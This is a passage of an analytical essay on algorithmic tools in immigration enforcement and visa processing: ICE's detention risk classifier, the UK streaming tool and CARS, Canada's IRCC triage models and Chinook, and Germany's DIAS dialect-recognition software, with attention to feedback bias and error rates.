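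The paper calls this gap "punitive bias" after allowing for differences in flight risk, caseload and office. The measured factors explain about 9 points of the 19-point gap in 2016. The rest could partly reflect things that officers knew but the database did not record. ICE acknowledged that the tool left out relevant facts, including threats to national security and a person's chances of winning the right to stay. Officers therefore had good reason to disagree with the tool in some cases, and the unexplained difference is weaker evidence of prejudice than the word "bias" suggests.

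The timing makes the innocent explanation less plausible. Officers' dissent rose from about 4% to almost 14% as the 2016 election approached, while the scoring rules stayed the same. On 26 September 2016, the ICE officers' union endorsed Donald Trump. Officers dissented from 43.5% of low danger ratings the next day and 53.1% the day after that, compared with 26% in the surrounding weeks. These figures cover only two days, and the statistical model in the same paper gives a baseline of only 7% for those weeks, so the size of the jump is doubtful. Still, nothing about the people in custody would explain why officers trusted their scores less right after the endorsement.

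Something similar happened in New York just before the 2017 edit. In February of that year John Kelly, the homeland security secretary, told officers to treat all immigration violations alike. According to Koulish and Evans, supervisors were then overriding about 15% of the recommendations for people rated as low danger, and by May almost 40%. In June ICE removed the release recommendation, and the override rate quickly fell.

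A manager who looked only at that rate would have thought the tool had improved. Koulish and Evans report that ICE officials used officer dissent as a core measure of how well the tool worked, so every time officers detained someone against its advice, they gave officials a reason to make the advice harsher.

None of this contradicts Hausman. Officers and supervisors who wanted more detention pushed headquarters towards a stricter tool, the new administration wanted the same thing, and the edited tool then restrained colleagues who would still have released people. A gradual rise in dissent during the spring can't by itself cause releases to fall suddenly when the tool was edited. But the rise in dissent does show that the edit wasn't random. If ICE gave its field offices other instructions in the same weeks, those instructions may have caused part of the fall in releases.

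The early national figures also complicate Frankel's account of a lenient tool and harsh officers. In February 2013 the tool recommended release in only 0.8% of cases and left the decision to the supervisor in 20%. Supervisors released about 10% of people, so at least nine in ten of those releases came without a recommendation to release. In other cases supervisors were harsher than the tool, which recommended detention without bond for 47% of people, while supervisors imposed it on 76%. When the tool made no recommendation, officers were free to release people but did so in a minority of cases.

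### Why the New York figures look so much worse

The fall from 10% to 5% that Hausman reports can seem small next to the fall in New York. Before February 2015, ICE's New York office released 50% to 70% of the people the tool rated low risk for both danger and flight. During 2015 it released 30% to 40% of them, and under Trump it released less than 5%.

Most of the difference comes from who is counted. Hausman's percentages are shares of all decisions, including those about people the tool would never have recommended for release. The most dramatic New York figures cover only the people with the lowest scores, who had the most to lose when the release recommendation was removed. If a tool recommends release in only a small part of the caseload, removing that recommendation can change nearly every decision in that part but move the overall rate by only a few points.

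The two caseloads differ as well. Almost 55% of the people in ICE's national records were in fast-track processes and not due to see an immigration judge. The New York analysis leaves out people with final removal orders or convictions that require detention, and New York is far from the Mexican border, where fast-track removal is most common. Nationally, ICE released 36,869 people in 454,891 decisions between 2012 and 2016, or about 8%. Leaving out people whose convictions required detention raises the release rate only to about 9%, because the fast-track cases remain in the total.

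A comparison of 2013 with 2018 includes the effects of the 2014, 2015 and 2017 edits and of two changes in arrest policy, whereas Hausman isolates a single edit. The low-risk group also changed in February 2015, when recent arrivals could no longer get a low flight score, so even the New York series does not cover the same kind of people throughout.

One New York table puts 86% of the 2014 cases in a "no bond" column, but the accompanying text gives 60% as the share ICE detained without bond. The difference is exactly 1,025 people, the number the report gives for releases that year, so the table apparently counts people who were released among those who got no bond. The 60% figure is the one to use, which means the rise to 98% detained without bond in 2018 was larger than the table suggests.

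### The case against the New York office

The New York records became public because the New York Civil Liberties Union, a rights organisation, requested them from ICE. They suggested a legal problem, however good the score was. Federal rules require ICE to consider each case individually when detention is optional, and an office that detains practically everyone, at every level of risk, does not appear to be doing that.

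Detainees made this argument in *Velesaca v. Decker*, a class action against the head of ICE's New York office. On 31 March 2020, Alvin Hellerstein, a federal judge in Manhattan, granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. He found that the detainees were likely to prove that ICE had a policy of refusing release, and ordered the office to stop applying it.

An immigration judge could release many of these people on bond, but only after they had spent weeks or months in custody. Detainees also had to request the hearing, and neither they nor the judge received the risk score. The class action challenged ICE's first decision on custody, which the agency must make within 48 hours of an arrest. That challenge was possible because the data showed a pattern that no single file would reveal.

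After the order, the detainees' side alleged that ICE was failing to comply, and the case later ended in a settlement. A new allegation that the practice had returned followed in 2025. Testing it would require the same kind of evidence as before, release rates for people at each level of risk, which ICE has been slow to hand over. The litigation shows that a court can forbid a blanket policy without determining what officers will do afterward, a difficulty that other outside checks share.

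### The tool in 2026

The tool has outlasted the policy it was meant to serve. Koulish and Evans wrote in 2021 that it still guided detention decisions under President Biden, and proposed that ICE give up detention as its main method of control. It is much less certain what the tool recommends in 2026. The scoring rules that Evans and Koulish obtained run only to 2016, the data on New York decisions end in July 2019, and Hausman's 2025 article concerns the 2017 edit.

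We therefore can't treat the 2017 rules as current or assume that a later administration restored the option of release. The published studies also don't show that any version of the score predicts who will abscond or commit a crime. ICE could partly test this with its existing records by comparing the scores of people it released with their later court attendance and arrests.

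## Does sorting applications change who is refused?

An ICE officer could see the detention tool's recommendation and disagree with it, but the triage software that visa departments use usually makes no recommendation. It puts each application in a queue, and an officer then decides whether to grant the visa. The British and Canadian immigration departments both maintain that their sorting tools therefore leave the decision to people.

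Sorting can still affect who gets a visa. An officer with 17 minutes for a file can phone the applicant's employer, while one with six minutes will probably take the employer's letter on trust. The queue may also determine which grade of officer reads the file, and in Britain the most junior officers can grant a visitor visa but not refuse it. If officers can see how the software rated an applicant, a label such as "high risk" may make an ambiguous bank statement look worse. An agency that counts past refusals as a sign of risk may keep sending the same groups to the strictest queue.

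### Red, amber and green

The Home Office began sorting visa applications with a "streaming tool" in 2015. *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (Bolt, 2017) describes its use at two visa offices. David Bolt was then the chief inspector of borders and immigration, an independent official who examines the Home Office's work.

After a clerk entered an application, the tool worked through a series of yes-or-no questions and rated it green, amber or red. Green meant low risk. Amber applications had little evidence either way, or a balance of good and bad signs. Red ones seemed more likely to fail because of the applicant's circumstances. The Home Office regularly updated the tool with data on known abuses, such as visitors breaking the conditions of their visas, and offices abroad could adjust it to local conditions. The ratings were sensitive to small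 changes in the tool, and staff in Croydon remembered that temporarily deleting a single question had turned some green applications amber.

The colour determined how fast officers were supposed to work. These figures are for visitor visas at Croydon. The refusals are from January and February 2017, and the times assume a seven-hour working day.

| Rating | Applications | Daily target per officer | Time per file | Refused |
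|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 75 | about 6 minutes | 3.6% |
| Amber | 3,662 | 35 | 12 minutes | 18.9% |
| Red | 6,421 | 25 | about 17 minutes | 51.4% |

Officers in Istanbul worked much faster than this in late 2016, averaging 137 decisions each per day, or just over three minutes per decision. Managers said that borrowed staff and longer shifts might explain part of the figure.

The colour also determined which decisions a manager checked. Managers had to review any decision that went against the rating, such as a refused green application or a granted red one, but had to review those that agreed with it only as part of general quality checks. An officer who granted a red application therefore made work for a manager, and Croydon had only five managers for more than 3,600 decisions against the rating in two months. Officers were told to keep no copies of the supporting documents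 when they granted a green application, so nobody could properly check the decision afterwards. Privacy International found a similar imbalance in the IPIC tool, where officials had to explain their decision only when they rejected the tool's recommendation.

### Did officers follow the colour?

Officers at Croydon refused red visitor applications 14 times as often as green ones. But a sorting tool that worked well would produce a large gap even if officers never saw the colours, because it would rate the weakest applications red. Officers also granted almost half of the red applications, so they didn't treat the rating as an order to refuse. They granted 72% of red applications to settle in Britain but only 62.5% of amber ones, the opposite of what would happen if they simply followed the colours. Bolt does not give the number of applications behind those two percentages, and it may be small.

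The better evidence that the rating influenced decisions is that managers appeared to use it to justify particular decisions when inspectors disputed them. Managers at both offices had earlier said that the rating was only an indicator of risk and was sometimes wrong. Bolt warned of confirmation bias, an unconscious reluctance to look for evidence that contradicts the rating, and thought that tight targets might make it worse.

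Bolt also saw a risk that the software would become "a de facto decision-making tool". Campaigners later quoted this phrase as a finding that it already had, but Bolt described only a risk. He was particularly concerned that officers might approve green applications they should have refused. Harm to honest applicants with a red rating is harder to establish. Years later, a Home Office manager told inspectors that under the old system "red was refuse and green was issue", but the Croydon figures do not support the claim about red. A firmer answer would require an experiment in which officers decided identical files with different colours, which Bolt's inspection did not include.

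### How refusals become evidence of risk

Bolt's account of the tool contains little about nationality. The Home Office confirmed in legal correspondence that nationality was one of the factors, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020). The department kept a list of "suspect" nationalities, and anyone who held one automatically got a red rating. For other applicants, nationality could still contribute to an amber or red rating.

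British equality law normally forbids officials to treat people worse because of their nationality, but a minister can authorise closer examination of visa applicants from particular countries. A country could get on the list if its nationals were associated with many "adverse events", which included visa refusals as well as overstaying and unauthorised work.

An invented example shows why counting refusals is a problem. Suppose that 1,000 people apply from each of two countries, and 100 in each group submit a forged document. The agency has long distrusted country A, so its officers check those applicants thoroughly and find most of the forgeries. They check applicants from country B quickly and miss most of the forgeries. Thorough checks also raise more doubts about honest applicants, and the officers wrongly refuse some of them.

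| Invented numbers | Country A, thorough checks | Country B, quick checks |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applicants with a forged document | 100 | 100 |
| Forgeries found | 80 | 30 |
| Honest applicants refused | 45 | 9 |
| All refusals | 125 (12.5%) | 39 (3.9%) |
| Forgers among those who get a visa | 20 of 875 (2.3%) | 70 of 961 (7.3%) |

If the agency lists every country with a refusal rate above 10%, country A goes on the list. Its applicants get thorough checks again the next year, the rate is again 12.5%, and officials take this as proof that they were right to list the country. They cannot tell from the refusal figures that the two groups are equally honest.

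For a fair comparison, the agency would have to take a random sample from each country and check both equally thoroughly. Looking only at visitors who had already received a visa would make country B seem three times as bad, because quick checks let more of its forgers through.

The error in this example stays the same from year to year. It would grow if a higher refusal rate led to stricter checks or made officers more suspicious. The campaigners who challenged the streaming tool said its bias did grow this way. Nobody outside the Home Office could test this claim, because the department never revealed how much weight the tool gave to each factor.

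### The legal challenge

The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a British charity, brought the challenge with support from Foxglove, a non-profit group that litigates over technology. Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), published by the charity's barristers, sets out the main arguments. JCWI argued that the tool discriminated directly on grounds of race, which in British law includes nationality. It also argued that the tool was irrational, because being on the list helped cause a nationality's refusals, which then justified keeping it there. Its third argument was that the tool encouraged confirmation bias.

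The legal argument depended largely on whether the colour ratings influenced decisions. The minister had authorised closer examination of applications from certain nationalities, but had not authorised giving them a lower chance of success. If the ratings only gave officers more time to examine a file, the Home Office could argue that it had stayed within that authority. Foxglove argued that the ratings contributed to the decisions, and pointed to the gap between red and green success rates. For the reasons above, that gap is weak evidence by itself.

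Refusal rates also leave out people who never apply because they expect to be refused. Foxglove's *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm* reports that universities and charities had stopped trying to bring colleagues from certain countries to Britain for work.

No judge ruled on these arguments, so the case set no precedent on whether a visa department may count its own refusals as evidence against a nationality. On 3 August 2020, government lawyers wrote that the Home Office would stop using the tool while it redesigned the process. The suspension, which JCWI had asked for, took effect on 7 August. The department did not accept the allegations, according to EIN's *Home Office suspends use of digital streaming tool for visa applications*, but it promised to carry out and disclose equality and data protection assessments for any new system. Chai Patel, JCWI's legal policy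 director, said the decision "effectively concedes the claim".

The timing also made it easier for the Home Office to concede. Neal (2023) reports in *An inspection of visit visa operations* that managers saw the pandemic, when few people were applying to travel, as a good time to replace the tool.

### What replaced the tool

At first the Home Office used a much simpler system. Clerks read each visitor application and asked four questions:

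- Had the applicant travelled to Britain or Ireland, or lived in one of a group of European countries, in the last five years?
- Would the trip cost no more than 10% of the applicant's yearly income?
- Had the applicant or their sponsor been in work for the past two years?
- Would the visit last less than a month?

An application with at least three favourable answers was "non-complex" and went to a junior officer, while the rest were "complex" and went to a more senior one. Nationality no longer counted directly, but the questions still affected some countries more than others. To pass the second question for a trip costing £1,500, an applicant needed an income of £15,000, which is far harder to earn in Lagos than in Dubai.

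The Home Office brought back a list of nationalities in October 2021, again under a minister's authorisation. The following month it partly automated the process and named it the Complexity Application Routing Solution, or CARS. The Home Office's *Complexity application routing solution (visits) (CARS(V))* (2023) gives the rules for a later version. The software first checks whether an application matches a "risk profile" (a combination of facts that officials have linked to immigration abuse) or contains a phone number or email address from an earlier fraudulent application. Any match makes the application complex. If there is none, the software looks for a single strong sign in either direction, such as previous travel that complied with the rules or a declared criminal record. It checks the remaining applications for nine weaker favourable signs, of which an applicant needs three, including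 at least one that officials can easily verify.

Junior officers may grant the non-complex applications but not refuse them. If they have doubts, they must pass the file to a senior colleague. This protects applicants from refusal by the least experienced staff, but the targets that Neal describes may have encouraged junior officers to ignore their doubts. They had to finish 40 to 50 applications a day, and a file they passed on did not count towards that target.

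Neal concluded that the Home Office had designed out the ethical problems of the old tool. Inspectors read 100 files and found no sign in 81 of them that the routing had influenced the decision. In the other 19, the officer had written that they had taken account of the routing, but staff said this was a standard line confirming that an officer of the right grade had dealt with the file. Several officers said they didn't look at the routing result. The change from "red" to "complex" may well have reduced the pressure to refuse, but reading case notes is a weak test of this, since officers would not write down an unconscious bias.

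The delays are much better documented. Of the visitor applications that arrived on 1 November 2022, the Home Office decided 92% of the non-complex ones within 15 working days, but only 50% of the complex ones. For applications that a junior officer had passed on, the figure was 30%. All the applicants had paid the same standard fee. A late visa, like a refusal, can make someone miss a funeral or a conference.

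Some people end up in the slower queue for weak reasons. One risk profile covered everyone of a certain nationality who applied for a six-month visa at a particular centre. The Home Office justified it on the grounds that about 6% of the people who fitted the profile had claimed asylum after getting a visa. The profile did not require any specific extra check, and inspectors could not see how it dealt with the risk. The Home Office replied that review by a senior officer was itself additional scrutiny. At one office, inspectors also heard that staff had to refer all first-time travellers from Africa to a senior caseworker, although the official rules did not require it.

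CARS has grown since then. Tuckett (2026) reports in *An inspection of overstayers* that CARS routed 896,185 visitor applications as complex between January 2024 and June 2025, or 21% of the total. A senior manager said there were over 200 risk profiles for visitors. The Home Office keeps the profiles secret so that applicants cannot evade them. By April 2025, it had also written rules for using CARS on family visas (*Complexity application routing solution (family migration)*, 2025) and on applications to join refugees in Britain (*Complexity application routing solution (family reunion protection)*, 2025).

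Part of the old feedback problem remains. According to Tuckett, the Home Office builds its profiles mainly from two sets of data: asylum claims by people who had received visas, and refusals for false statements, forged documents or undisclosed facts. The second set is narrower than all refusals because an officer has to identify some deception, but officers find more deception where they look harder. Neal reports that in one week officers in Croydon found 80 to 100 forgeries in applications sent for extra checks, notably more than before CARS. The checks were clearly useful, but they also supplied new evidence against the groups already under scrutiny, while forgeries in the other queue were more likely to go unnoticed.

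The Home Office does not use overstaying to build the profiles because it considers its own departure records too unreliable. Yet overstaying seems the most relevant measure, since a visitor has to convince the officer that they will leave.

### The sham-marriage tool

Schwarzmann notes that the Home Office also uses an algorithm to detect suspected sham marriages, which couples enter into for immigration purposes. The Public Law Project, a British legal charity, began legal action over it in 2023. Bulgarian, Greek, Romanian and Albanian nationals failed the screening more often than others, according to figures the department had disclosed.

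A higher failure rate does not prove that the tool is unfair, since sham marriages may be more common in some groups. It would help to know how many of the investigated couples of each nationality turned out to be genuine. Investigators would also have to check some couples who had passed, for the same reason that the agency in the invented example needs a random sample from both countries.

### Canada's models for visitor visas

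Canada's immigration department, IRCC, uses triage mainly to speed up approvals. IRCC's *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary* describes a 2018 pilot that sorted online visitor visa applications from China. The department also built a model for India, and in January 2022 it extended the system to all visitor visa applications from outside Canada (IRCC, 2022).

The models identify routine applications and approve their "eligibility", meaning that the person meets the requirements for a visitor. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) gives one example of routine applications, those from certain people whom Canada had already approved for a visit in the past ten years. For routine applications, an officer must still assess admissibility, which covers matters such as criminal records and security, and make the final decision. The models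 sort the remaining applications by complexity and send them to officers, who assess eligibility themselves.

Canadian officials derived some of the sorting rules from past applications. In 2017, according to IRCC, senior managers approved a plan to run machine learning on those applications and use the results to generate "if-then" rules. The finished rules are fixed, but they still reflect officers' past decisions. The department says that such automation, across several programmes, has assessed more than 7 million applications.

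The fullest recent description is IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing that helps the minister answer questions in Parliament. Officers learn in training that the lack of an automatic approval does not mean they should refuse an application. IRCC has introduced similar models for spouses and partners, for visitors who want to extend their stay, and for young people seeking work permits under an exchange programme. The note's list of key projects does not include a model for study permits.

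The same note describes a separate tool, the Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, which since 2023 has used machine learning to find patterns in cases where officers had confirmed fraud or other misuse. The department then uses these patterns to select new applications for further verification. It does not pass the tool's outputs directly to the officers who decide the applications, which should reduce the risk that a label will make them suspicious. The feedback problem remains, because the tool can learn only from fraud that officers have already found.

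### Chinook is something else

Lawyers and journalists have often confused these models with Chinook, another tool that Canadian visa officers use. IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024) describes it as a program based on Microsoft Excel. Chinook gathers in one place the information that the department's main case system spreads over several screens. It contains no machine learning and does not sort or score applicants. The Federal Court has treated an officer's use of it as irrelevant to whether a decision was reasonable.

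Chinook can nevertheless warn officers about applications. Experienced officers enter "indicators" and keywords, and the program alerts colleagues when an application matches one. Some are favourable, such as a wedding that calls for a quick decision, while others point to a trend or a particular concern. The department keeps the keywords secret and does not track their use worldwide, so it can't tell whether officers refuse flagged applications more often than similar ones without a flag. A colleague's warning could make an officer more suspicious of an application, just as a machine's rating could.

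IRCC found in a December 2020 study that Chinook made officers 18% to 30% more efficient, partly because they spent less time reviewing each application. The department says this time fell because officers waited less for slow computer systems, and it denies that they review applications less thoroughly. Both claims could be true, but measuring officers' speed does not show how thorough their reviews are.

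### Can a model that only approves harm anyone?

IRCC's main safeguard is that its models can approve eligibility but never refuse it. If a model does not approve an applicant's eligibility, an officer reviews the application, as officers used to do for everyone. If officers judge these applications exactly as before, the model does not disadvantage these applicants, and it may help them by freeing officers' time.

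But sorting changes the mix of applications that officers review. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 people apply and 100 of them should be refused. If the model approves 600 sound applications, officers are left with 400, including all 100 that should be refused. Among the applications they review, the share that should be refused has risen from one in ten to one in four.

Now suppose that a large unexplained bank deposit appears in 30% of the bad applications and 10% of the sound ones. Before the model was introduced, officers saw 120 such deposits, 30 of them in bad applications. Afterwards they see 60, and 30 are still in bad applications. The chance that an applicant with such a deposit ought to be refused has risen from 25% to 50% among the applications officers see. An officer who relies on that experience will become more suspicious of these deposits, although honest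 applicants have done nothing different.

That officer would also be counting the same facts twice. An applicant may have missed automatic approval because she had never travelled to Canada, which the officer can see in her file and may already hold against her. Treating the lack of automatic approval as a bad sign would then count her travel history against her again.

Training might prevent this. In an impact assessment for a set of tools that staff built from hand-written rules, IRCC (2023) said officers learn not to let triage results influence them. The user manual also states that the groups give "no guidance whatsoever on client risk level". The department therefore knows about the danger, but telling officers to ignore a label doesn't show that they do. Hiding the label would be safer, though officers who receive only the leftover applications could still guess why they received them.

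Earlier decisions can also affect later ones. If an earlier visa helps someone qualify for automatic approval, a person whom an officer wrongly refused in 2024 will find it harder to qualify in 2026, even if the model itself never refuses anyone.

Extra officer time could instead prevent some refusals, because an officer could ask for a missing document rather than refuse the application. If IRCC kept the same number of officers and they spent almost no time on the 600 approved applications, they could give each of the other 400 up to two and a half times as long. This benefit would disappear if the department used the time saved to cut staff or raise targets. IRCC acknowledges that complex applications will take longer.

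The available evidence does not show that Canada's models have caused wrongful refusals. IRCC's usual defence is that the software is banned from refusing applications automatically, but this does not rule out such harm because the ban limits only what the software does. By the department's description, its quality checks on the rule-based tools test whether officers would make the same positive eligibility decisions. These checks can catch a tool that approves too readily, but they cannot catch an officer who has become too strict with the applicants the tool did not approve.

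IRCC could test this by sending officers a random sample of the applications its model would approve, unmarked and mixed in with their ordinary work, instead of approving them automatically. If officers refused a noticeable share, automatic approval would be protecting some people from refusals that similar applicants just outside the model's rules still face. The department could also put some of the applications the model did not approve into a pile with the same mix of strong and weak cases as before sorting, and see whether officers granted more of them there.

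## Can speech analysis show where a person comes from?

Judgements about where someone learned to speak, unlike most visa refusals, can be tested on speakers of known background. They matter a great deal to asylum seekers without papers. A man who says he fled Aleppo will usually have a much weaker claim if officials decide that he grew up in Tunis. When German officials announced a trial of dialect software in March 2017, they feared that people from other Arab countries were claiming to be Syrian to improve their chances of staying, according to the Associated Press article *Germany to test dialect analysis software on asylum-seekers* (2017).

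### What a human analyst compares

Analysts normally work from a recording of the applicant talking. Germany's asylum office, the Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF), has commissioned expert reports on applicants' speech since 1998, using interviews of about 30 minutes.

The analyst listens for pronunciation, vocabulary and grammar that differ from place to place. In Cairo the Arabic word for "camel" starts with a hard g, while in Damascus it starts with a sound like the s in "measure". The everyday word for "what" is *eh* in Cairo, *shu* in Damascus and *shinu* in Baghdad. A single feature is weak evidence, since people pick up words from neighbours, spouses and television. The analyst looks at how many features fit the claimed region, and whether they fit another region better. Voice matching, which is used to judge whether two recordings come from the same person, is a different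 task with its own errors.

Speech reflects the communities in which a person learned to talk and to live with others, which linguists call the place of socialisation. It does not show citizenship, which is a legal status. A stateless Palestinian who grew up in Damascus may sound just like neighbours who are Syrian citizens, and a Syrian citizen who grew up in Kuwait may sound different from them.

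The *Guidelines for the use of language analysis* (2004), written by 19 linguists in the Language and National Origin Group, say that an analyst can sometimes draw reasonable conclusions about the country where a speaker was socialised. Officials may weigh those conclusions with other evidence, but they should not ask the linguist to determine nationality. An analyst needs current expertise in linguistics and in the particular language, including how it differs from neighbouring languages. Native speakers without that training do not qualify, because people can speak a language well without being able to explain how it works.

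Under the same guidelines, linguists should express their certainty in words such as "likely" or "highly unlikely" and refuse requests for a percentage. If a recording is too short or too noisy, they should ask for a better one or decline the job. They must also be ready to conclude that they cannot answer the question from the speaker's language. Ethnic Hazaras speak the same variety of Dari in Afghanistan and in Pakistan, so an analyst might identify the region where a Hazara grew up but not the country.

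Not every agency met that standard. In *Identifying the asylum speaker*, Maryns (2004) re-examined a case from the Belgian migration agencies' language desk and argued that, given the methods and resources of the time, the desk's identifications should be trusted only with reservations.

Official figures record how often experts confirm a claim, but they don't measure how often the experts are right. The German figures come from the government's written answers to opposition members of the Bundestag, the federal parliament. According to Deutscher Bundestag's *Einsatz von Spracherkennungssoftware durch das Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (2018), experts wrote 702 reports on cases that BAMF sent them in 2016. They confirmed the claimed country in 324 and could not confirm it with certainty in 378. For 2017, they had confirmed it in 256 of 454 reports by early April 2018.

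The unconfirmed cases may include honest people whose origin was hard to identify from their speech. Measuring the analysts' error rate would require a blind test, in which they judge speakers of known background without being told what background each one claims.

### What a language report may assert: MN and KY

The leading British case was partly about analysts whose reports went beyond language. Two asylum seekers, MN and KY, said they belonged to a persecuted minority in Somalia. The Home Office bought reports from Sprakab, a Swedish company, which linked their speech to Kenya and also commented on how much they knew about Somalia. An earlier tribunal decision had encouraged judges to give Sprakab's reports considerable weight.

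In May 2014 the UK Supreme Court dismissed the Home Secretary's appeal. Lord Carnwath, who wrote the judgment, accepted that tribunals could rely on language reports, even those by anonymous analysts. But a report had to show that its author had expertise in each subject it covered, and a language expert should not give an opinion on the claimant's general credibility. The court also held that tribunals must examine the reasoning in each report and should not decide in advance how much weight to give a particular company's reports.

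An asylum judge may stop believing a whole claim after reading that the claimant's account of his home town "sounds unconvincing", even if the analyst who wrote this was qualified only to assess his pronunciation. The ruling lets the judge disregard the remark and consider the linguistic evidence. This protection works only if the analysis includes reasons the judge can examine, and a computer-generated percentage comes with very few.

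### Germany's dialect software, step by step

Manzotti reports in *A European language detection software to determine asylum seekers' country of origin* that seven EU countries and Switzerland were using language analysis in asylum cases by 2022. Germany is the only one to have automated it. Its migration office, BAMF, introduced the Dialect Identification Assistance System (DIAS) in 2017, along with other identity checks, including searches of applicants' phones. The large number of arrivals in 2015 and 2016 had put the office under pressure. It was also embarrassed by the case of Franco A., a German far-right extremist who had obtained protection by posing as a Syrian.

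BAMF can use DIAS on applicants aged 14 or over who have no valid passport or equivalent, or whose documents look doubtful. It normally does so when they lodge their claim, before the asylum interview. BAMF's *Sprach- und Dialekterkennung DIAS Release 3.1* (2022), a tutorial for its office staff, explains the procedure. A staff member enters the case number and a telephone extension on a web page, and the system calls that extension. An interpreter relays the instructions. After a tone, the applicant takes the receiver and speaks for at least two minutes.

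Applicants have to describe a picture in their mother tongue, as fluently and in as much detail as possible. Verfassungsblog's *Where Are You Really From?* (2026) describes how software analyses the recording. One technique reduces the sound to a list of numbers that describe how it differs from average speech. The software also measures how often particular speech sounds occur and analyses some of the sentence structure. It then compares the results with a stored statistical model of each language or dialect and calculates the probability of each, for example 85% Gulf Arabic, 10% Levantine and 5% Maghrebi.

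These percentages describe how well the recording fits one stored model compared with the others. "85% Gulf Arabic" does not mean there is an 85% chance that the applicant comes from a Gulf state. It is also different from the software's overall recognition rate, which also happens to be about 85%.

The staff member then checks the quality of the recording, including the amount of speech and background noise, and records again if necessary. One click sends the report to the applicant's file. The quality check addresses a problem that members of parliament raised in 2018. They had obtained a DIAS report on a 57-second recording that contained less than 26 seconds of speech, although BAMF's instructions required two minutes. The government acknowledged that short recordings could cause errors and named one other known source of error, the small number of speech samples on which the models were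 based.

### The training data and the 85% figure

DIAS covers five broad groups of Arabic dialects (Maghrebi, Egyptian, Levantine, Iraqi and Gulf) as well as Dari and Farsi, the forms of Persian spoken in Afghanistan and Iran. It also covered Pashto, another Afghan language, from July 2022 until BAMF dropped it in April 2023. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Einsatz von Dialekterkennungssoftware im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* lists the number of recordings behind each model and the recognition rates as of August 2022.

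| Model | Training recordings | Recognition rate |
|---|---|---|
| Levantine Arabic | 6,680 | about 85% for Arabic overall |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1,968 | |
| Maghrebi Arabic | 1,823 | |
| Gulf Arabic | 1,812 | |
| Iraqi Arabic | 1,158 | |
| Farsi | 1,759 | 73% for Farsi and Dari |
| Dari | 614 | |
| Pashto | 5,404 | 78% |

BAMF bought most of the recordings from the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania and a few from the company Clickworker. It added its own anonymised samples for Arabic. The consortium's director, the linguist Mark Liberman, was sceptical about the 2022 expansion. In AlgorithmWatch's *The BAMF’s controversial dialect recognition software*, he stressed that he was no expert on Persian languages, but called drawing sharp lines between spoken Iranian Persian, Dari and Pashto "probably pretty much hopeless". BAMF has since given up on Pashto, even though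 Pashto had far more training data and a higher recognition rate than Dari and Farsi.

The recognition rate comes from BAMF's own tests. The government explained in Deutscher Bundestag's *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (2018) that testers run the software on several hundred Arabic recordings that language experts have validated and that were not used to build the models. Keeping the test recordings separate is good practice. But recordings that experts can label with confidence are probably easier for software too, so the rate may be lower for the people BAMF tests.

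The government's figures are also inconsistent. In December 2018 it put the average success rate at about 85%, and the rate for Levantine at over 90%. In August 2022 it told parliament that the rate for Arabic had been about 80% from 2017 to 2020, and had reached 85% only after BAMF first trained the models in 2021. In November 2023 it gave a figure of 87%, but by 2026 BAMF was again claiming "up to 85%". Differences of a few percentage points greatly change how reliable a result is.

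An outside evaluation might have settled this. The government said in 2018 that it planned to involve scientists, and in 2022 that it was preparing to bring in a German university. A technical university in Nuremberg evaluated DIAS in 2024. As of June 2026, the evaluation's results were unpublished and had no publication date, according to Verfassungsblog. BAMF last properly checked the quality of its training data in 2023.

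Staff get little training in judging the output. In 2018, office staff were trained for about four hours on DIAS and three other identity tools, with some basic theory and practice on a device. Verfassungsblog reports that BAMF still doesn't properly train its staff in how the software works or where it fails, and gives them no specific training on automation bias or selective adherence.

### How often the result goes against the applicant

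Caseworkers record by hand whether a DIAS report supports what the applicant said. The table's figures for 2020 and 2021 come from the Deutscher Bundestag, those for 2022 from its *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen und Künstlicher Intelligenz im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*, and those for later periods from Deutscher Bundestag (2024).

| Period | Uses of DIAS | Reports that did not support the applicant |
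|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9,923 | 21% |
| 2021 | 15,052 | 22% |
| 2022 | 29,632 | 22% |
| 2023 | 43,593 | 20% |
| January to June 2024 | 2,431 | 9% |

The government gave no reason for the collapse in 2024. New asylum applications fell by only about 30% that year, too little to explain it. *Registration of the asylum application* (Riemer, Rau and Schalast, 2026) treats the fall in unsupportive reports as a sign that the software had become more accurate. But the share of such reports would also fall if BAMF tested fewer people who were misstating their origin, or fewer honest people whose dialects the software handles badly.

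The government warns that the hand-entered figures have limited reliability. In 2018 caseworkers recorded an outcome for only 2,333 of 6,285 reports, and 427 of those (18%) did not support the applicant. Results varied widely between offices. At Heidelberg, 2 of 354 reports did not support the applicant, compared with 61 of 112 at Eisenhüttenstadt.

Nationality probably explains much of that gap. About half the people tested at Eisenhüttenstadt said they came from Sudan or Chad, while hardly any of those at Heidelberg did. DIAS has no separate model for Sudanese Arabic. In the national figures for 2021, reports failed to support the claims of 46% of Sudanese applicants, compared with 8% of Algerians and 5% of Moroccans, whose dialects belong to the Maghrebi group. Dishonesty seems unlikely to explain such a large difference, although the figures can't rule it out.

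The most striking change was for Yemenis. Reports failed to support the claims of 9% of them in 2021 and 72% in the first half of 2022. But those percentages could come from as few as 2 of 23 reports and 13 of 18, so they are a poor basis for conclusions about Yemenis' speech or honesty.

The critics' argument is harder to make for Syrians, who accounted for about half of all uses. Between 27% and 31% of their reports were unsupportive. If the software recognises Levantine Arabic as well as the government said in 2018, errors on honest Levantine speakers would explain less than 10 of those percentage points. Some of the remaining applicants with unsupportive reports may have come from elsewhere, as the government suspected. But not all Syrians speak Levantine Arabic. Many in the east speak dialects closer to Iraqi Arabic, and many in the north are native speakers of Kurdish, for which DIAS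 had no model.

### What a contradiction is worth

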